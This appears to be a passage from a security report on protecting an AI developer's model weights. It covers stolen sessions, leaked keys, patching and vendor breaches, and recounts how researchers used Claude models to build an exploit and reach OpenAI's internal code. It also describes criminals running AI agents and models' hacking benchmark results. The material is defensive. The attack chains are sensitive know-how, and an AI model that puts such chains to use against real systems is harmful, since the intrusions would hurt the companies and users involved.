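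CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies, had two-factor login. According to CircleCI (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software missed it. The malware copied a single sign-on session that had already passed the two-factor check. The intruder used the session from another location, explored CircleCI's systems on 19 December and stole customers' keys and tokens on 22 December. The data was encrypted, but the intruder had taken the encryption keys from a running program.

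CircleCI only began to investigate on 29 December, when a customer reported suspicious activity. By then the intruder had been gone for a week. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for the production systems, so the intruder could create them too. An AI developer should have the same worry about any engineer who can create credentials for its weight storage.

### Keeping infostealers off work computers

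A company can require a managed device, a computer that it owns or administers, for every work login. This would have excluded the contractors' personal machines in the Snowflake case, and it would also exclude employees' home computers. Bilodeau and Bergeron found that 26% of all victims, and 16% of those infected through games, had access to some company's infrastructure. They attributed 15.5% of the gaming cases to personal use of a work computer and 5% to a work computer shared with family. Most of the rest presumably involved a home computer also used for work.

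The company has to check the device throughout the session. If it checks only at login, a thief can take a token from a managed laptop and use it on an unmanaged one. An access gateway can prevent this by requiring a device certificate for every connection, provided the certificate's private key is stored in hardware that malware can't copy it from. Another weakness is that managed laptops can be infected too, as one was at CircleCI.

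The company can reduce that risk by letting its computers run only approved programs. This should block most game cheats and pirated software. It might have helped CircleCI, whose list of malicious files includes PTX.app, a Mac application that few companies would have approved.

ClickFix is harder to block with a list of approved programs, because the fake Claude Code sites run their malware inside PowerShell and mshta, which come with Windows and are allowed by many such lists. A company can block mshta for nearly everyone, but some engineers need PowerShell or a similar tool. Engineers also write and run new programs all day, so a strict list would stop much of their work. An AI developer could apply the strict list to computers that can access the model weights and let engineers experiment on separate machines that can't.

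### What a shorter session achieves

Suppose an employee logs in every 30 days and receives a token that lasts 30 days. An infostealer copies it at a random point in that period, and the thief sells the log two days later. The token still works unless it had less than two days left when the thief took it, so the buyer has a 28 in 30 chance (93%) of getting a live session. A live session will last another 14 days after the sale, on average.

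If the token lasts one hour, it expired at least 47 hours before the sale, so the buyer can't use it to get in. The log may still contain useful passwords and keys. A criminal must replay a one-hour token before it expires, which leaves 30 minutes on average if the theft happens at a random moment.

A one-day limit would have protected the company from this buyer just as well as the hourly limit. The hourly limit helps only against faster criminals, who may be getting more common. Flashpoint reports that criminal groups are feeding new logs to AI agents that test active sessions automatically.

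Short sessions do little to stop a thief whose malware is still active on the device. When the old token expires, the employee logs in again with the hardware key, and the malware copies the new token. The thief may lose access for a few minutes at a time, and a more capable intruder can avoid even that by working through the employee's own browser. Many infostealers run once and do not remain on the device, so short sessions are a good defence against bulk token theft. But a mid-tier attacker who has chosen a particular company has a reason to keep the malware running.

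Two other gaps are easier to close. Many services issue short-lived access tokens but let the browser renew them with a refresh token that lasts much longer, and Okta points out that malware can steal refresh tokens too, so the hourly limit does little unless renewal requires the employee's key or proof that the request comes from the same device. An intruder can also use a single hour to create a longer-lasting credential if the employee has permission to create one, as CircleCI's engineer did. Creating such a credential should therefore require a fresh login, and also a second person's approval if it gives access to the weights.

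Lassak and colleagues measured 16.5 seconds for a login with a key and fingerprint. At that speed, eight logins a day would cost about $840 in staff time per employee per year, compared with about $105 for one login a day, assuming 230 working days and $100 an hour. These figures leave out the cost of interrupting people. I would therefore require a login daily for most applications, and hourly for administrator accounts and anything that can reach the weights.

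### Tying a session to one device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a web standard that Google developed with Microsoft, make short sessions possible without repeated logins. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain the design. In outline, it works like this:

1. After the employee logs in, the site asks the browser to start a device-bound session.
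2. The browser has the computer's security chip create a new pair of cryptographic keys. The private key can't leave the chip, and the browser sends the public key to the site.
3. The site stores the public key with the session and issues a cookie that soon expires.
4. When the browser needs a new cookie, it proves that it still has the private key by signing a challenge from the site, as in a passkey login. The site then issues another short-lived cookie.

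A thief can still copy the current cookie and use it elsewhere until it expires. After that, the thief needs a signature from the employee's security chip to get another one. The browser renews the cookie in the background, so the employee doesn't notice.

Deployment is at an early stage. Google released DBSC to the public in Chrome for Windows in early 2026, and in April Ackerman and colleagues said that macOS support would follow in an upcoming Chrome release. On 28 May, Google announced general availability in Chrome for Windows, with the protection on by default for users of Google Workspace, its business suite (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Other websites must add support before their users benefit, and DBSC does not yet cover computers without a suitable security chip.

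SSO leaves companies with a more serious gap. An employee's session with the SSO service may be bound to the laptop, while the applications behind it issue ordinary cookies that a thief can use on any device. Google is working on a way to bind the applications' sessions to the same key. Until that is ready, a company needs to check which of its applications support DBSC themselves and put the others behind a gateway that checks the device.

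Google says theft fell significantly for sessions it protected with DBSC, but it published no figures with that claim. Because DBSC ties a session to one device, there is good reason to expect a large effect against thieves who sell cookies for use on other machines. An infected laptop is still unsafe, because malware that stays on it can keep copying new cookies or act through the browser.

### Detecting and cancelling stolen sessions

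If a stolen token still works, the company may notice that someone is using it from an unusual place or device. Okta's product rechecks a session when its network address or device changes and can end the user's sessions across several applications. The intruder at CircleCI connected through commercial data centres and VPN services, which should have stood out if the engineer whose token was stolen normally worked from home or an office.

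Criminals try to avoid these checks with the proxies and anti-detect browsers they use to replay stolen tokens. A company that ends a session whenever the IP address changes will also log out employees who travel or switch networks. Accepting tokens only from a fixed list of IP addresses is stronger, but remote staff then have to connect through the company's network. Neither measure stops an intruder who works through the infected laptop.

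Companies can also pay Flare, Flashpoint or a competitor to search new logs for their employees' accounts, which can uncover infections that antivirus software missed. This works only once a log reaches a place the vendor can see. Flare acknowledges that it misses private channels and direct sales, and thieves who steal sessions for their own use have no need to advertise them.

Once a company suspects a theft, it has to cancel every session and credential the thief may have reached. On 4 January 2023, CircleCI shut off the engineer's access at 16:35 UTC, removed production access from nearly all staff by 18:30 and had replaced the exposed servers by 22:30. Replacing its customers' GitHub tokens took from 31 December to 7 January, even though GitHub raised CircleCI's request rate limits. CircleCI also had to ask customers to replace other keys themselves.

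A token's format can add another delay. Servers can check a JSON web token without looking it up in a central database, so they may keep accepting it until it expires, even after the company has cancelled the session. The delay is at most an hour for a one-hour token, but if a token lasts months, the company needs a way to block it on every server that accepts it, and should test that method before an intrusion.

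## Keys and secrets held by software

Programs also have to log in to other systems. A training job reads data from cloud storage, a build system copies new code to production servers, and a research script sends questions to another company's model. Each uses a service credential, which engineers also call an API key, a token or a secret. A hardware key can't protect these logins because somebody has to touch it, and nobody may be there when a job restarts. So the program holds the credential itself, and in the simplest arrangement this is a fixed string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Cloud interfaces are open to the internet by design, according to *State of Cloud Security* (2026) from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring. A thief can therefore use a stolen key from anywhere.

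### Where keys leak

Keys usually leak because an engineer pastes one into a program to get it working, saves the file to a code repository and forgets about it. Deleting the line later doesn't remove the key, because the repository keeps every earlier version. Notebooks, the documents in which researchers mix code with its results, can save a key that the code printed. Programs also write keys into their logs. Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can carry a developer's configuration files, and any keys in them, to every server that runs the image.

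GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public code on the hosting site GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits (saved changes to code) grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly, though GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, presents the problem as accelerating. The total also depends on how GitGuardian filters out false positives. It originally counted 23.8 million secrets for 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), but lowered that figure to about 21 million after reprocessing old data with stricter filtering. Some of the secrets it detects no longer work.

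GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, though company repositories are probably larger than the average public one. An intruder with one employee's login may be able to search all of a company's internal repositories. GitGuardian also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems.

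The best evidence about secrets on developers' own machines comes from data that criminals stole. Malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through software packages and collected keys from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian rescanned the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. However, 59% of the machines were build servers, so the figures do not describe developers' laptops alone.

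Leaked secrets can stay useful for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed were working in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of those that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later. The sample excluded secrets that were already dead at the first check, so GitGuardian's headline is too broad in applying the 64% figure to all secrets leaked in 2022.

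### How many intrusions start with a credential

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) gives two very different sets of figures for the second half of 2025. On Google's cloud, 27.2% of intrusions into customers' systems began with weak or missing credentials, down from 47.1% in the first half of the year, and 44.5% began with a software flaw. Among the incidents Mandiant handled on all the major cloud and online-software platforms, 83% began with an identity problem and 2% with a software flaw. The 83% includes phishing, deceptive phone calls and compromised vendors. Stolen credentials in the narrower sense accounted for 21%.

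The samples probably differ because the first includes automated break-ins by people who want to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, while the second consists of incidents serious enough for the victim to call in Mandiant. The second is closer to the attacks an AI developer should worry about. Neither sample separates keys held by software from logins held by people.

Attackers also use credentials after they break in. Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) reviews published incidents and finds that every attacker who got beyond the edge of a victim's cloud used valid accounts. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence and chose the incidents itself, so the finding is a pattern in well-documented cases rather than a measured rate.

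### Leaks at AI companies

The security company Wiz searched for leaked secrets at the private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, which includes Anthropic. Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, left out the few companies not on GitHub and found verified leaks at 65% of the rest.

Wiz searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scan does. It checked the full history of repositories, deleted copies, build logs and shared code snippets, including in the personal accounts of people it had linked to each company. One leaked key from one such person was enough for a company to count as having a leak, so a company with hundreds of engineers could easily be counted. But not every larger company had a leak. One with 60 public repositories and 28 GitHub members had none, while another with no public repositories and 14 members had at least one.

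In the most worrying case, an unnamed company leaked a token in a deleted copy of a repository. The token gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anyone who found it could presumably have downloaded the weights without hacking skill, although Wiz does not say how valuable the models were. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked keys with management rights over its own account, some in notebooks. LangChain and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the affected company or got no response.

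Wiz sells software that finds exposed secrets, and Google Cloud's *Secure everything you build and run with Wiz* now markets it too. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the headline percentage, but the individual cases are specific and two of the companies are named.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) covers a much broader group, the AI apps that anyone can publish on Hugging Face and a similar site, Replicate. The most common leaks included 662 RSA private keys and 125 keys to Hugging Face itself. Container images on the two sites held another 357 and 393 leaked tokens. These numbers are small for a study of roughly 940,000 apps on Hugging Face alone, but they show the limits of scanning, because Hugging Face already checks for secrets and still missed many.

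### Finding keys and storing them centrally

A company can't replace keys it doesn't know about, so the work starts with an inventory. For every service credential, the company should list the owner, what the key opens, which programs use it and when it was last used. Engineers can then delete unused keys immediately. The inventory will turn up many old keys. Datadog found that about 30% of AWS (Amazon's cloud) user accounts with an active key had one more than three years old.

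Scanners look for known key formats and for strings too random to be ordinary text. A scan on the engineer's computer can block a commit before the key leaves the machine, and a second scan at the code host catches commits from anyone who skipped the first. The company also needs to scan old versions of the code, logs, container images and chat.

Some scanners try each key to see whether it works, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. GitGuardian estimates that a company acting only on keys confirmed to work would miss 46% of critical keys, because those can't be tested automatically. The estimate relies on GitGuardian's own risk scores, but the gap is plausible, since a scanner can't easily test a password for a company's internal database.

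A central secrets store, or vault, keeps keys out of code. A program requests its key from the vault when it starts, and the vault logs the request. Engineers can also replace a key more easily because they change it in one place. But a vault concentrates the risk. In mid-2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored with their apps, and advised affected users to replace them. The vault must also verify which program is making the request, and if the program proves its identity with another permanent key, the company still has to protect that key.

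### Credentials that expire

A better solution is for the platform that runs a program to vouch for it. When a build system on GitHub deploys code to AWS, this works as follows:

1. An administrator writes a rule in the AWS account that lets jobs from a particular repository use a particular role, which is a set of permissions.
2. When a job starts, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository.
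3. The job sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and compares the details with the rule.
4. AWS returns a credential with the role's permissions, which expires after a short time, typically an hour.

There is no permanent AWS key for anyone to paste into a file. SPIFFE, an open standard, provides similar identities for programs on a company's own servers.

An intruder who controls the build system can still request fresh credentials, as in a 2025 case that Google Cloud describes. A malicious software package stole a GitHub token from a developer's computer. The intruders used it to explore the company's GitHub environment and extract a service account's credentials, then requested temporary AWS credentials in the normal way. These gave them a role that could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights. All this took less than 72 hours. They then read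 stored files, destroyed production servers and made the company's private code public.

Narrower permissions would have delayed or blocked them. A system that only updates existing servers doesn't need permission to create administrator accounts, and a training job that saves one model's weights doesn't need to read every other model's. Companies can also restrict where a credential works. Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS had rules limiting access to trusted accounts or networks, up from 40% in 2025.

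### Rotation and revocation

Some services accept only permanent keys, so a company has to replace, or "rotate", them on a schedule. If it does so every 90 days, a thief who copies a key at a random moment has 45 days on average to use it, which is plenty for an intruder who needs three days. Rotation works much better against old leaks. Google Cloud reports a break-in in late 2025 that used AWS keys probably exposed in a 2022 incident at a password-management provider.

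To rotate a key without an outage, engineers create a second key, move every program to it, check the logs for any remaining use of the old key, and then disable the old key. The hard part is finding every program, because copies of the key may be in build settings, container images and other teams' code. GitGuardian says many teams leave a leaked key active because they are afraid of breaking something.

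If a leaked key can reach the weights, the company should disable it first and then repair any programs that this breaks. Taking down the exposed file does not disable the key, and GitGuardian found keys that still worked after their owners had closed off the server that exposed them. The company should also check how the key was used while it was exposed, including whether anyone used it to create new credentials. By default, Google Cloud automatically disables service account keys that it finds exposed.

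Outsiders are often the first to notice a leak, so companies need someone to read their warnings. While studying leaked cryptographic keys with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and the response rate was under 10%.

### Why research makes this harder

Researchers write a lot of code that runs only a few times, and setting up a role for an experiment can take longer than the experiment. Their jobs often share a cluster, a pool of machines that many people use. If those jobs also share an account, nobody can tell from the logs whose job used a key, and anyone on the cluster may be able to read a key left in a shared folder. Training runs are expensive and can last for weeks, and a credential that expires every hour could interrupt one if it isn't renewed reliably. The cluster's scheduling software can handle much of this by giving each job an identity linked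 to the researcher who started it and renewing the job's credentials until it ends. None of the surveys above measured leaks inside a research cluster.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code, can also leak keys. An agent working on an engineer's computer may be able to read every key stored there, and people also paste keys into their instructions. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 agent sessions and contains 38 different Google keys, 19 Anthropic keys and 8 AWS keys. Those counts are low, but somebody else could read the session records containing the keys. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a standard that connects AI models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

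A less reliable claim, from GitGuardian, is that code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at twice the normal rate in 2025. GitGuardian reports that an average of 3.2% of these commits leaked secrets over the year, but its highest monthly figure is 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't exceed the highest month, so the two figures must count different things. By December the monthly rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human developers.

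*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* proposes putting a vault between the agent and outside services so that the key never enters the text the model reads. An attacker could still trick the agent into requesting a harmful action, so the key also needs narrow permissions.

### What migration costs

Switching to short-lived credentials mainly takes engineering time, and the evidence on how much is only indirect. Datadog found that 54% of organisations that deploy from GitHub to AWS used only short-lived credentials in 2026, up from 45% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. The share was 22% on Google Cloud and 5% on Microsoft's Azure. Another 22% of the AWS group used both short-lived and permanent credentials, which suggests that setting up short-lived credentials is easier than removing the last permanent ones.

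In an invented example, a company has 500 permanent keys. It deletes 100 unused ones, which takes half an hour per key, and replaces 320 simple ones at four hours each and 80 difficult ones at 24 hours each. The migration takes 3,250 hours and costs $325,000 at $100 an hour, with the difficult keys accounting for 59% of the total. If 30 of the difficult keys give access to the model weights, replacing those first takes 720 hours, or 90 working days for one engineer.

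The company should block the creation of new permanent keys before engineers start working through the list of existing ones, or the list will keep growing. AWS and Google Cloud both have a setting for this. Azure's AI service creates permanent keys by default, and Datadog found that 97% of organisations using the service had left them switched on.

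## Patching and configuring systems exposed to the internet

Some intruders get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, without needing a person's login or a program's key. Such flaws were the starting point for 31% of breaches in Verizon's latest data, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, and for 32% of the intrusions in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Software flaws have risen to the top of Verizon's ranking, but they have led Mandiant's for six years, so the pattern is less new than Verizon's ranking suggests. Stolen credentials were the starting point for only 9% of Mandiant's cases, SecurityWeek reports.

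### The race between a fix and its exploitation

A vendor that publishes a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. They compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Then they scan the internet for systems that still run the old version. Meanwhile, the defender has to hear about the fix, find every affected system, check that the fix doesn't break anything and install it.

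Most companies are slow to fix security flaws. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the typical time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, while the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days for production systems. According to a summary by the security company PT Security, the organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already used by attackers.

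Attackers often exploit flaws before any patching schedule could fix them. PT Security's *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate of the average time to exploit as minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the fix came out. Patching can still help, because an average can combine two very different groups. If attackers exploit half of the flaws 30 days before the fix and the other half 16 days after it, the average is also minus seven, and a company that patches within two weeks avoids the second half.

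A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 data went undetected for 14 days. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and pass the access to another group. SecurityWeek reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Anyone who patches an exposed system late should therefore also search it for signs of a break-in.

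### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

*Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a small security company, got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code in under 72 hours. They wrote it under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob.

The forum runs on Discourse, a discussion program whose makers also host it for OpenAI. On 23 July 2026, the researchers looked at how Discourse handles uploaded images and noticed that it passed one format to a software library called libheif. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed copy, and the model found that some security fixes were missing. The library's developers had corrected the faulty code about a year earlier without documenting the change as a security fix. Debian, the version of Linux that supplied the library, never added the correction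 to the package that Discourse used.

Opus 4.8 couldn't turn the flaw into an attack that worked against Discourse's normal settings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and the new model produced a working exploit in about three hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. The researchers adapted it to the forum's type of server, and the rest happened on 25 July (times in UTC):

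- **05:00–06:00:** They took control of the forum server.
- **08:00–10:00:** They reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.
- **13:30–15:30:** They entered an employee's account, proved they could reach the internal code, and stopped.
- **22:49:** OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its side, about 14 hours after the first report.

People sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A fault in OpenAI's single sign-on (SSO) system let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there, including the employee's. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and this employee had connected it to the company's private code on GitHub. As proof, the researchers had Codex propose a harmless change to an internal repository. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using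 Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the break-in to June, which conflicts with Hacktron's own timeline.

Deutscher also relays a Wall Street Journal report that the repository holds OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that the researchers chose not to read anything sensitive. They describe access to code, and possibly to Slack and email, but not to model weights.

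OpenAI made the repair quickly, within fourteen hours, but it was acting on a helpful report that a criminal wouldn't have sent. Hacktron tried attacks on the same library at several other companies, and Trent reports that only Shopify noticed, even though the researchers sent thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them.

### Which control would have broken the chain

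| Step in the intrusion | One control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The forum passes a malicious image to the faulty library | Refuse image formats the forum doesn't need, or run the library's latest version |
| The image takes over the forum server | Process images in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with no access to the rest of the server |
| The forum server opens ChatGPT and Codex accounts | Issue forum logins that work only on the forum |
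| An employee's Codex account opens internal code | Require a managed device or a fresh hardware-key login before Codex can reach company code |

Ordinary patch management would probably have missed the flaw, because a scanner that compares installed software with a list of published flaws can't find one that nobody has recorded. OpenAI also couldn't have updated the forum's software itself, because Discourse hosted it. Discourse added a sandbox within two days of the report, and the sandbox also protects against undiscovered image flaws.

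The third control is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on how the intruder got into the forum. Trent points out that a break-in at any other service using the same login path would have had the same result. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has not publicly described the login fault, so it is unclear how hard the repair was.

Companies can add a cheap second safeguard by barring work accounts from community forums, event sites and other minor public systems. Employees who answer questions on the forum can use a separate account with no connection to internal tools. Even with the login fault in place, an intruder would then have gained only an account with no access to anything important.

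### Inventories and patch deadlines

A company can't patch or isolate a system it doesn't know about. It should keep an inventory of every address reachable from the internet, listing each one's owner, its software, the login system it uses and the internal systems it can reach. Teams often set up servers without telling anyone, so the company also needs to scan its own addresses from outside, as an attacker would.

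The list has to include the libraries inside each program. In July 2026, an entry reading "Discourse, current version" would have looked fine without showing the vulnerable image library. The list also has to record what is actually running, because an administrator could install an update and remain vulnerable. Hacktron warns that updating a self-hosted copy of Discourse through the web interface may leave the old image library in place.

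Staff can't fix every flaw at once, so the order matters. A sensible rule for an AI developer is to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue within 48 hours on exposed systems, and other critical flaws on those systems within a week. The rest can follow the SL2 schedule. If engineers can't meet the deadline, they should disconnect the system or turn off the vulnerable feature until the flaw is fixed. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows seven days for critical fixes on production systems, which looks too slow for a flaw that criminals are already using.

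CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after attackers have used it, so the catalogue always lags. The patching deadlines therefore work best against criminals who reuse known exploits on many targets, and much less well against a mid-tier group using a flaw others don't yet know about. Sandboxes and separate logins defend better against that group.

### Outside tests and bounties

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 on 1 September. It stressed that the award was for the fault in its own login system and that its bounty rules explicitly excluded testing the forum. The exclusion may be reasonable, because the servers belong to Discourse and OpenAI can't freely invite people to attack them. But it means that researchers who follow the rules won't test a route that criminals can use. A company can close this gap by getting the host's permission for a paid test, or by letting testers attack a copy of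 the site. OpenAI now has a partnership with Hacktron to look for flaws in its systems, according to a banner above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*.

Bounties can also attract criminals. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The attacker also appeared to collect other people's bug reports to plan attacks, so a company should guard reports of unfixed bugs as carefully as passwords. Sorting reports can become a bigger burden than the payments. CIS notes that backlogs forced the closure of HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty and the bounty programme of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

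### What these controls cost

Costs depend heavily on how many systems a company exposes. The table shows costs for a hypothetical developer with 300 exposed systems, ten of them minor public sites, assuming rates of $100 an hour for its own engineers and $200 for outside testers.

| Control | Assumed work in the first year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 320 hours to build, then 8 hours a week | $73,600 |
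| Urgent patching | 40 urgent fixes at 12 hours each | $48,000 |
| Separate logins for minor sites | 40 hours for each of ten sites | $40,000 |
| Outside test | Three testers for four weeks | $96,000 |

The total is about $258,000, less than the $325,000 in the earlier example of replacing permanent keys. It leaves out bounties, routine updates and the cost of outages from rushed patches. An outage that interrupts a large training run could cost more than the labour, but training clusters shouldn't be reachable from the internet. The separate logins should come first because they are the cheapest item and would have stopped the Hacktron intrusion.

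### What AI changes for criminals

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Verizon's researchers also blame the rise in exploited flaws more on patching backlogs than on AI, though they expect new models to make it worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. But Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Mandiant's at the end of that year, before some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen since it began testing. Those came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

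Hacktron's work gives a rough idea of how quickly AI models are getting better at building exploits. Earlier in 2026, Pedhapati used a Claude Opus model to build an exploit for the outdated browser engine inside the chat program Discord. It took about a week, 20 hours of expert guidance and $2,283 in model fees, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. In July, Opus 5 produced its first working exploit of the image library in about three hours. The targets differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 also worked on the same problem, and only Opus 5 solved it.

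Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic argues that AI matters less for writing exploits than for speeding up the rest of an attack. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider, extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Anthropic concludes that lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

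Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. There is also no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. The cases are still good evidence of what small groups can do, because Anthropic could see how the attackers used its models.

Anthropic could also block those attackers, but nobody can block them from using an open-weight model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long criminals might have to wait for an open-weight model to match a frontier one. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months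 for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The longer tests included a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. A full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the Claude models. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the attacks. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so the results overstate what the models could do against a company that monitors its network.

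If the same lag applied to Opus 5, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would arrive between late November 2026 and late February 2027. AISI warns against assuming the lag will stay the same, because its results don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

### Whether a defence rated in 2024 still holds

Hacktron's three researchers spent about three days on the intrusion, and Trent puts the model fees for their whole campaign across many companies at under $3,000. That is roughly the size of an OC2 effort. In 2024, RAND's experts gave an OC2 attacker a 20–40% chance of success with a previously unknown flaw and an OC3 attacker 60–80%. The Hacktron case suggests that some OC2-sized efforts now have a 60–80% chance. It doesn't show that an average criminal could do the same, because the researchers were experienced specialists who had already studied OpenAI's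 systems.

How much AI weakens a 2024 rating depends on the controls behind it. Patch deadlines, obscure configurations and antivirus software that looks for known malware protect a system by making the attacker spend time, and AI cuts that time. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Other controls work however fast the attacker is. A hardware key will not sign for a fake site, and a forum login that opens only the forum does not help an intruder reach anything else. A developer that met SL2 in 2024 mainly through patching and scanning should therefore no longer assume that it can stop commodity attackers, while one that relied on separated systems and narrow permissions has lost much less protection.

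AI attackers can also exploit basic security failures. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in 2026. In eSecurityPlanet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, an adviser at the security company Huntress said the agents relied on a standard type of web flaw and exposed tokens, as human attackers do every day.

Defenders can use the same models and have some advantages over attackers. They can read their own source code, test without hiding and often get the strongest models first. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tool scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 10,561 serious problems, about one per 114 changes. OpenAI also gives vetted defenders access to a specialised hacking model.

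Fixing flaws was a bigger bottleneck than finding them. The image library's developers had corrected their code a year before Hacktron attacked it, and companies already take 43 days to deal with the flaws they know about. Ten thousand more findings help only if somebody fixes them, so tools that shorten the wait are more promising. In November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, open-source software that lets AI agents block an exploit on a running Linux server while engineers test the permanent fix. It is too new to have a track record.

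AI developers' security teams can also copy Hacktron's method by keeping a file of attacks on their own systems that almost worked and giving it to each new model on the day it comes out. Opus 5 finished in one night what Opus 4.8 could not, so waiting for the next annual test would leave criminals months to try the same thing.

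## Breaches through vendors and service providers

OpenAI could not patch the help forum that Hacktron broke into, because Discourse ran the servers. AI developers rely on many outside companies for payroll, customer support, website statistics, data labelling and the code libraries in their programs. An intruder who gets in through one of these companies may never face the developer's hardware keys or patch deadlines. The developer can still limit what data each vendor holds and which systems it can reach, which works better than trying to find out in advance which vendors are secure.

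### How often a third party is involved

Third parties played a part in 48% of confirmed breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The 30% share was double the previous year's 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The third parties include suppliers, vendors, hosting partners and IT support providers, according to Tech.co's *Verizon Study* (2025).

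In 2024, Verizon widened this measure to include breaches through flaws in a supplier's software as well as break-ins at the supplier itself. If the 2026 figure uses the same definition, many breaches that started with an unpatched flaw are also part of the 48%.

A few large campaigns may explain some of the increase. One break-in at a popular vendor can expose hundreds of customers, and each may count as a separate breach. The thefts from Snowflake customers fell within the period covered by the 2025 report, and the Salesloft Drift thefts fell within the next one. The trend is good evidence that attackers often get in through vendors, but weaker evidence that the average vendor has become less secure.

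### Four ways in

An intruder can use a vendor in four main ways, and each one bypasses different controls.

| Way in | What the intruder controls | The customer's controls that no longer help |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor holds a copy of the customer's data | The vendor's systems | Logins, device checks, network monitoring and egress limits |
| An outside application has a token for the customer's systems | The token | MFA, managed devices and short employee sessions |
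| A contractor has a login | The contractor's account | Hiring checks, and often managed devices |
| A software package contains malicious code | A program inside the customer's network | Firewalls and every login step |

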